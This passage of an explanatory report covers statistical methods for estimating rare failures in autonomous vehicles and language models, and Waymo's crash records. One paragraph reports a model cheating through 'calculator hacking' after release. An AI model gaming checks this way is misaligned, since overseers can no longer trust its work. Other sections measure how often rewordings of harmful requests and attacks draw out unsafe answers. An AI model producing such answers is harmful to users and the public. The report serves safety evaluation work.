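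The error is small here because the engineers were right that ice was the main danger. If they had focused on another danger and simulated very few icy trips, they could have missed 84% of the risk. If q excludes a kind of failure, the estimate will be too low even when averaged over many repetitions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where the weights can become so large that the estimate collapses, even though the sampler produces more failures.

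The ideal q contains only the trips that fail, in their natural proportions. Every weight then equals the true failure probability, and a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing which trips fail, but engineers can approach it step by step with the cross-entropy method:

1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as the average speed of the other cars, and start near the natural values.
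2. Run a batch of simulations and rank them by how dangerous they were.
3. Treat the most dangerous 1%, for example, as provisional failures, and weight them by p(x)/q(x).
4. Change the settings to make those runs more likely, and repeat with a new batch. The cut-off for danger moves towards real failure.
5. Fix the settings, run new simulations, and calculate the weighted estimate.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied this to a complete driving system, including the network that interprets camera images. The car drove with five others along a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of motorway in California. The researchers trained the other drivers to imitate people in highway videos. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision (the time left before impact if nobody changes course) fell below a fraction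 of a second. The cross-entropy method shifted the simulations towards traffic that boxed the car in, with the vehicles behind it driving 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

That gain is modest, and it shrinks when the runs used for learning are counted. For a version of the car that relied mainly on laser scanning, the researchers used 500,000 runs to learn the sampling distribution and 100,000 to make the estimate, which they compared with an estimate from 100,000 plain runs. For the rarest event, importance sampling gave about 20 in a million with a standard error of 9, and plain sampling gave 20 with a standard error of 14. A larger plain sample of 1.3 million runs gave 12, with a standard error of 3.

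For the camera-based car, the importance-sampling estimates were between 33% and 56% lower than the plain-sampling estimates at all four danger thresholds. At one threshold, importance sampling gave 1.9 in 10,000 and plain sampling gave 4.3 in 10,000, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. O'Kelly and colleagues consider the importance-sampling estimates better calibrated. Chance may explain the pattern, since the four thresholds share many of the same runs, but the same pattern would also appear if the learned distribution neglected some kinds of failure.

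### Subset simulation

Engineers can avoid choosing a dangerous distribution in advance by approaching failure in stages. In subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, they set a series of levels that come ever closer to failure, such as smaller and smaller gaps between the cars. A run cannot reach a level without passing all the easier ones, so the failure probability is a product:

P(fail) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(fail | last level)

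Each factor is the chance that a run which has reached one level will reach the next. The factors are moderate even when their product is tiny, so engineers can estimate each one from a reasonable number of runs.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) sets the levels during the search. In a simple version, engineers simulate 1,000 trips and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among those 100 becomes level 1. The engineers copy the 100 trips until they have 1,000 again, then alter each copy slightly at random. They accept or reject the alterations by a rule that preserves the natural probabilities, and they undo any alteration that takes a trip back above the level. They now have 1,000 trips typical of the most dangerous tenth, and they repeat the process.

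Suppose the failure probability is one in a million, and the engineers use six levels with a chance of one tenth each and 1,000 runs per level. The relative variance (the square of the relative error) for one level is

(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009

If the levels are independent, their relative variances approximately add, giving 0.054 for all six. The relative error is the square root of this, about 23%. For the same error, plain sampling would need 1/(0.000001 × 0.054), or about 18.5 million runs, about 3,000 times the 6,000 that subset simulation needs. For a failure probability ten times smaller, plain sampling needs about ten times as many runs, while subset simulation needs one more level and has a slightly larger error.

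This calculation assumes that all runs are independent, both within and between levels. In practice they are not, because most are altered copies of a few survivors. If the copies are so alike that 1,000 of them provide only as much information as 200 independent runs, the error rises to 52%. Plain sampling could match that error with 3.7 million runs, so the gain falls to about 600. Engineers can make the copies less alike by altering them many times, but each alteration requires another simulator run.

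Subset simulation can also miss a whole kind of failure. The invented car's first 1,000 trips would have a 37% chance of including no icy trip, although ice causes most of its failures. Unless a later alteration changed the weather to ice, the estimate would omit these failures. The method also needs a measure of closeness to failure, and *SCARCE* (2026) notes that designing one requires detailed knowledge of how the system fails. The gap between two cars is an obvious choice, but a system that fails by misreading a sign may have no such measure.

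Norden and colleagues used the method on OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that had covered more than 10 million miles on public roads. They simulated ten-second highway drives with five other vehicles in varying weather, and counted a failure whenever the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. OpenPilot failed in about one run in 10,000, or once per 1,250 miles. For events this rare, subset simulation reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain runs, but plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000. The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance about a hundredfold compared with plain sampling, even when plain sampling was given extra runs to match the computation used in the search.

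The figure of 1,250 miles does not describe OpenPilot as people use it, because the simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot have, and the researchers did not model the system that monitors the driver's attention. The failures themselves were more informative. Many happened in rain or when the sun shone into the camera. In one, the vision software correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but the planning software used that information poorly and accelerated into the car. Engineers who tested the two components separately would not have found this failure.

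*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the sharp levels with gradual ones. Each stage makes dangerous runs somewhat more likely without excluding safer ones. The method uses the slope of the danger score to choose how to alter each run. It also uses a neural network to reshape the space of conditions so that successive stages overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate.

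They compared this method with plain sampling and ordinary subset simulation, giving each the same number of simulator runs. For the rocket and the toy car in the table below, they obtained the true failure probability from 50 million plain runs. The errors in the table are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report over ten trials. For the racing programs, they could do only two million plain runs for the reference value, so those errors show only how much the estimates varied between trials.

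| System and failure | Failure probability | Error, plain sampling | Error, subset simulation | Error, neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket misses its landing pad in gusty wind | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Toy car performs poorly on a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing program A does very badly | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B does very badly | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

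Subset simulation performed very well on the rocket but worse than plain sampling on the toy car. The toy car's failures lay in a thin, irregular region of conditions, and the altered copies could not move around in it easily. An engineer who does not know the shape of the failure region therefore cannot expect the gain shown in the worked example.

Other researchers had proved that the toy car's controller would succeed from any starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, and the controller failed 16 times in a million. The two racing programs had almost the same average score, but program A was more than twice as likely to do very badly. Plain sampling could not reveal this difference with the same number of runs.

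### Teaching the traffic when to be dangerous

Importance sampling becomes harder as trips get longer. The weight of a run is a product of factors, one for each decision by every other vehicle. If the simulator makes those vehicles slightly more aggressive throughout the trip, hundreds of factors multiply and the weights vary enormously. Liu and Feng point out that many methods have therefore been limited to short scenes with few vehicles.

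Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, let the vehicles around the one being tested drive naturally nearly all the time. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The weights that correct for this change are products of probability ratios. Each ratio is exactly 1 where the driving is left natural, so the weights stay manageable.

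The network has to learn which moments to choose. To avoid the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng describe, the researchers removed the time steps in which no vehicle was close enough to cause a crash. In a preliminary experiment, they rewarded two networks for causing crashes, training one on all the data and the other only on the critical moments, which made up 0.7% of the time steps. The second network learned to cause crashes, while the first made no progress.

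For a car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway, plain sampling needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Sampling with the trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Over 25-kilometre trips, it needed about 940 times fewer. As a check, the researchers also ran 234 million natural tests, in which the car crashed 0.16 times per million, or about 37 times in all. With the trained traffic, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests. After weighting, the crash rate, mix of crash types and impact speeds agreed with those from the natural tests within the precision of the experiment.

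The researchers first let the network collect its own training data as it learned, and this version of the experiment produced the kind of underestimate described earlier. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the final crash-rate estimate was too low. They solved the problem by collecting the data with a separate sampler that did not change. They could recognise the error because they had run hundreds of millions of natural tests. Engineers usually use importance sampling because they cannot run that many natural tests.

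Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic that its software processed as real. They reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Plain sampling would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track, so nobody could use it to confirm these results.

### Protection against missed failures

A simple way to guard against the confident underestimate is to keep drawing some of the runs from the natural distribution. Engineers often choose dangerous scenarios using a substitute model, which may fail in different places from the real system. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore draw a fixed share of tests from the natural distribution and run the rest where the substitute predicts failure, correcting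 the substitute as results come in. They show that this covers every failure with probability one, but only if testing continues indefinitely.

The protection removes much of the speed advantage. Suppose half of the invented car's runs follow the natural mix of weather and the other half are icy. No weight can then exceed 2, so a single dry failure can no longer ruin the estimate. But wet and dry failures, which account for 16% of the risk, now appear half as often as in plain sampling. The engineers therefore need about a third as many runs as with plain sampling, a much smaller reduction than the 90 icy failures suggested.

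Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the same kind of mixture to obtain a guarantee. They start with a set of states from which a simplified model predicts that the system will behave safely. For a car with cruise control, a state might be its speed and its distance from the car ahead. They then test the set in a more accurate simulator, learn roughly where failures occur, and draw a share α of the runs from that region and the rest from the whole set. This limits every weight to W = 1/(1−α). With probability at least 1−β, the true failure probability is then no more than

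Z + √( 2V·ln(2/β) / N ) + 7W·ln(2/β) / (3(N−1))

Here Z is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. Unlike an ordinary error estimate, this limit holds for a finite number of runs, even if the engineers are wrong about where the failures occur.

For a simulated quadrotor drone, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling and a true value of about 1.37%. This removed most of the unnecessary margin, but the failures were not very rare. For extremely rare failures, the last term of the formula keeps the limit too high. At 95% confidence and with the drone's mixture, that term is about 10/N. Engineers would therefore need more than 10 million runs to certify a rate of one in a million, even if they saw no failures, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. The other methods in this section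 save many runs by assuming that their search found the important failures, an assumption that Dietrich and colleagues' guarantee does not need.

### What the simulator has to include

All these estimates depend on a model of the world, and some mistakes in the model are easy to correct. If the invented car moves to the city where 1% of trips are icy, the engineers can reuse their 90 simulated failures, as long as they know how common ice is there. They change each failure's weight from 1/900 to 1/90, which raises the estimate for failures on ice from one to ten in a million without any new runs.

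Other assumptions are harder to notice. Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution for the truck's sensor errors instead of measuring them. The distribution is meant to represent the worst performance the specification allows, so any sensor meeting the specification should do at least as well. Their model also treats the error at each moment as independent of the last. If a real sensor errs to the same side for several seconds, the model will greatly underestimate the probability of that sequence. They also leave open how well the simulated collisions match reality.

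O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their method can still find dangerous scenarios when the natural probabilities it assumes are inaccurate, although the estimated failure rate will be wrong. Engineers can examine such a scenario and fix the fault without knowing how often the scenario will occur.

No method can find an event that the simulator cannot produce. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that in their work "all failures are in the modeled domain by definition". Norden and colleagues found failures in rain and glare because they let the weather vary. Feng and colleagues modelled the shape of the road and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather or temporary changes such as roadworks. At each step, a vehicle in their simulator could change lanes to the left or right or choose one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking, so no sequence of moves could produce a pickup that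 faces one way and travels another.

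## Estimating rare failures of language models

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million messages. A developer who tries 10,000 test prompts has a 1% chance of seeing one, but at that volume users will see about 2,500 a day. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, and a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 750,000 dangerous answers a day.

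Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect. A chatbot takes in text and produces text, so developers can cheaply run the real system thousands of times instead of simulating it. But they don't know what distribution of requests it will face in the future, and some users will try to cause failures.

Chance also affects both the prompts and the answers. A model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them, so a test that records one answer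 per prompt would miss nearly all of the requests that can lead to a harmful answer.

### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They extrapolate Q(n), the elicitation probability reached by only one query in n, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries.

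They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the highest of many random values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. At high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls along a straight line. Converted back to probabilities, the line becomes

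−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−c)

where C and c are positive constants. Jones and colleagues find them by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a billion and the worst of 1,000 has one in a million. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in size by a third, from −9 to −6, and the law predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. A developer who had never seen a bad answer could therefore forecast that the worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of one in 10,000, and the worst of a million about one in 60.

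Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to produce a harmful response. In most tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling.

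The Gumbel forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries, missed by a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

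The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among up to 500,000 queries, each answered once. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average factor of about 20. The researchers had only 100,000 distinct queries per substance, so the largest simulated deployments repeated some queries.

A smaller experiment used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for useful instructions. The error in the worst-query forecast fell to a factor of about 1.5. But with 100 to 500 answers per query, the experiment could not measure probabilities much below one in 500, which left less room for large errors.

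Predicting failures in one day of ChatGPT messages from 1,000 test queries requires extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues expect their law to hold at such scales, but they tested it only over a factor of at most about 1,000. The fit also depends on only ten queries. If a different kind of query causes most failures at large scale, as ice does for the invented car, those ten may not reveal it.

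Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer instead of the chance of the fixed sentence, and their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate. But they used 30% of their queries to predict the other 70%, so they extrapolated by a factor of only 2.3.

### Outputs that never appear in samples

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. To be able to check the estimates, they used three small models, with one, two and four layers, that read random strings of tokens such as English words or fragments of Python code. Each model always outputs its most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often that will be a particular target token. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected target tokens with probabilities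 between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One favours input tokens that individually push the model towards the target. The other changes an input one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter together.

The main alternative uses activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Wu and Hilton recorded the final activations, 512 numbers per input, for 65,536 random inputs. They split each list of 512 numbers into its component along one chosen direction and the remainder. They then combined every component with every remainder to make 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and counted how many would produce the target token. If both parts contribute equally, estimating the probability p of an event takes about 1/√p real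 samples instead of 1/p. For a one-in-100-million event, that is about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million.

The calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently, but Wu and Hilton could only make them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. They also tried a baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The table shows each method's average loss, where lower is better. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high.

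| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had a lower loss than recombining activations on all three models. On the largest, importance sampling with a random walk reduced the loss by 44% compared with a constant guess, while recombining activations reduced it by 18%. Recombining activations still did worse when given many more samples, so Wu and Hilton attribute the difference to the independence assumption.

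The ranking depends on how the scoring treats an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the target and returned zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and added a method that applies subset simulation to activations. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat both kinds of importance sampling on all three models and at least matched recombined activations. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, recombined activations did better than the new method because they tend to overestimate.

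Even the measured "true" probabilities are uncertain for events this rare. A one-in-a-billion event occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48% of its value. Parulekar and Liu also point out that their sampler may find activations that no actual text would produce.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation methods because importance sampling has to find an example of the failure. In their example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy if the codes are treated as random. Activation methods might similarly estimate the probability of a failure that no search can find. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops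 this idea by tracking the statistics of activations from layer to layer, but for simple networks with random weights, not trained language models.

### Whole answers and long tasks

Real failures usually involve a whole answer, and importance sampling becomes harder as answers get longer, as it does with longer car trips. The sampler is a modified copy of the model that fails more often. If the copy makes every token 1% more likely, a 1,000-token answer becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

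Angell and colleagues matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Their reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, in which such an event appears once on average, so they are a weak check on estimates for the rarest events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports larger savings for rarer events. Its method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for the training of the modified copy, for simple events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, such as certain tokens appearing in the text. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

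Liu, Didier and colleagues use a method called Weighted Ensemble, which resembles subset simulation and does not use a modified copy of the model. The model starts many answers at once, and at intervals the program groups the unfinished answers by signals from inside the model. It copies answers from groups with few members, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

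Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished answers look ordinary and 10 look suspicious. The program generates 500 continuations from each group. The suspicious group made up 1% of the original answers, so its 500 continuations share a total weight of 1%, or 0.00002 each. If five of them end in failure and no ordinary continuation does, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. A poor signal makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The estimate can also miss failures that begin in answers that look ordinary.

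That is a concern for agents, which use a language model to carry out long tasks with tools. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents on long research tasks and found that early signs of uncertainty did not predict failure. These agents often abandon one line of search for another, so an unpromising start may be a poor predictor of the outcome. The internal signals in Weighted Ensemble are different and might work better, but Liu, Didier and colleagues tested them on single answers.

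*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes from failed software and computer-use tasks. Agents rarely caught and corrected their first mistake, so it usually carried through to the end of the run. Rare errors therefore matter much more in long tasks. If an agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making an uncorrected mistake at each step, it has a 9.5% chance of making at least one in a 1,000-step task.

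### A learned measure of closeness to failure

There is no obvious measure of how close a language model's answer is to being harmful, as the gap between two cars is for a crash, so *SCARCE* learns one from examples. A neural network turns each example into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings of failures and normal cases should form separate groups. A formula the researchers call a ruler scores how close an embedding is to the failures, and these scores set the levels for subset simulation.

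For a failure probability of one in 100,000, the researchers calculate that subset simulation needs about 100,000 samples, while plain sampling needs ten million. They did not measure this hundredfold reduction in an experiment. In a test on distorted images of handwritten digits, where failures were fairly common (about 4 in 1,000), SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation, but it used about 50% to 60% more queries.

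For language models, SCARCE counts an answer as a failure if a safety judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gives a probability above 80% that it is unsafe. SCARCE measures the distance between answers using embeddings from inside the same judge, so that the distances match the judge's decisions, but they may also reflect its errors. If the judge labels a type of harmful answer as safe, SCARCE will not count it and may not search near it.

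The best ruler's estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average. The reference probabilities had a margin of error of about 28%, so this result doesn't show that the estimates were that close to the true probabilities.

SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee that, under its assumptions, its estimate has a 95% chance of being no more than 20 times the true probability. This protects against exaggerating the risk, but it doesn't provide the upper limit on the true risk that a developer needs when deciding whether to release a model.

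### Changing users and deliberate attacks

Developers can use past conversations to approximate the unknown distribution of users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

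The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It put the rate of calculator hacking, a form of cheating, at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate later found was 35 per 100,000. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, but for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, they beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

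To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Over one model release, changes in what users asked mattered less than how closely the simulation matched real use. Inaccurate simulation is also a familiar problem in testing autonomous cars.

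These results concern fairly common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. At 2.5 billion messages a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold could happen about 75,000 times a day.

Small changes in wording can raise the chance of a harmful answer far more than the average effect suggests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording. Testing only one version of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

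SCARCE treats attackers as a fixed share of users and multiplies that share by the failure rate under attack. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and 10% of attacks succeed, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000. If the share of attackers rises to one in 100, the overall failure rate rises tenfold even though the model has not changed, just as the invented car becomes more dangerous in an icier city. Developers can redo this calculation when the share changes, but attackers can also change their methods. SCARCE had an error of about 42% when tested on a different style of attack with the old calibration. The error fell to about 3% after recalibration with labelled examples of the new attack, but developers will not have such examples the first time someone uses a new attack.

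## What the records of deployed fleets show

Once a system is in public use, engineers can count its failures instead of forecasting them. Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, so the available crash rates for driverless cars cover only Waymo's cars. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver.

### Crash rates and the human benchmark

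Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences. The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the estimate for human drivers is exact.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference (95% interval) |
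|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer (85% to 99%) |

The human crash rates start from police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which gives the right rate to compare with a robotaxi's record. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

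The researchers also raise the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They do not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Human crash rates also vary with the time of day and peak between midnight and 4 a.m. Robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving late at night and in dense districts. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used traffic-volume data to adjust the benchmark for the hours when Waymo's cars drive. People who drove at the same times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than this adjusted benchmark (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer airbag crashes (80%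 to 93%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

These are all Waymo's own studies. The most recent in a peer-reviewed journal is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data have the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169.

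### Independent checks

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the crash reports that companies file with the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

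The reduction varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 76% for Phoenix, 71% for Los Angeles and 35% for San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo's figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it counts only crashes with injuries, while IIHS also counts crashes that only damage property. The IIHS comparison is probably somewhat unfair to Waymo, because many people do not report crashes that they should, whereas companies risk penalties for leaving one out, and a light knock can break an expensive sensor.

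Minor crashes are plentiful but support only a weak conclusion about how Waymo compares with human drivers. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour, and nobody has a good count of how often human drivers have collisions that small.

An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers Waymo's injury figures without any improvement in driving. Jang (2026) studied this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using federal reports from several companies, and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. The share was 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

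If all of Waymo's cars had carried passengers, and injuries had risen in the same proportion as in Jang's sample, Waymo would have had, by a rough estimate, 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes were below their benchmark by about as much as injury crashes were.

Jang also found a weakness in the reports, which the companies write themselves. A language model classified each crash from the company's description. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes these errors to how the companies framed the events.

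### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough to support one. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts two deaths in the crashes that all autonomous-vehicle companies had reported to NHTSA since 2021.

If both deaths involved Waymo's driverless cars, their rate is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The American rate for human drivers has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo's rate could therefore be anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to about double it. If neither death involved Waymo, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 1.1, so its cars could still be about as deadly as human drivers.

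With two deaths so far, Waymo would need to reach a total of about 578 million miles without a third to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, the human rate Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the previous three months. At that pace, it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027.

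Waymo may need more miles, since people are still dying in crashes that involve its cars. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a man in Dallas died in August after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. If this counts as a third death, Waymo would need about 711 million miles.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for robotaxis. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths, while Waymo's method counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash. A fair comparison would need the rate at which human-driven cars are involved in fatal crashes on the same streets.

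The mileage in a single city can also be too low to show whether a fleet reduces serious injuries. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

### Disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public figures on self-driving cars came from California's disengagement reports. Companies with a testing permit had to report each time the autonomous mode was switched off because the technology failed or safety required it. In most cases, a test driver took over. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles driven between December 2024 and November 2025. The department says the reports are not designed for comparing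 companies.

Newspapers and investors often made that comparison anyway, usually by dividing miles by disengagements. The result depends heavily on the test driver. In the same car, a cautious driver who takes over whenever the car hesitates produces a worse figure than one who waits to see what happens. A company can also improve its figure by testing on easier streets. If neither the car nor the driver notices a mistake, there is no disengagement to report.

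The reports also leave out most of the driving. Companies do not have to report disengagements in cars that run under a deployment permit, which they need in order to charge passengers. Waymo, the only robotaxi company with that permit, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Companies also do not have to report disengagements in simulation, on private roads or in other states.

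California stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly, companies must now report their mileage, failures of the driving system, and every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or tow it away. The Department of Motor Vehicles had previously learned of such stops from social media and the news. Companies must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, but only for cars under a testing permit, so the rule does not cover robotaxis that carry paying passengers.

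### From near misses to collisions

Hard braking can indicate a near miss, and near misses are far more common than crashes. If engineers knew how the two were related, they could estimate a crash rate without waiting for crashes. One way to make that estimate is extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast the worst answers of language models.

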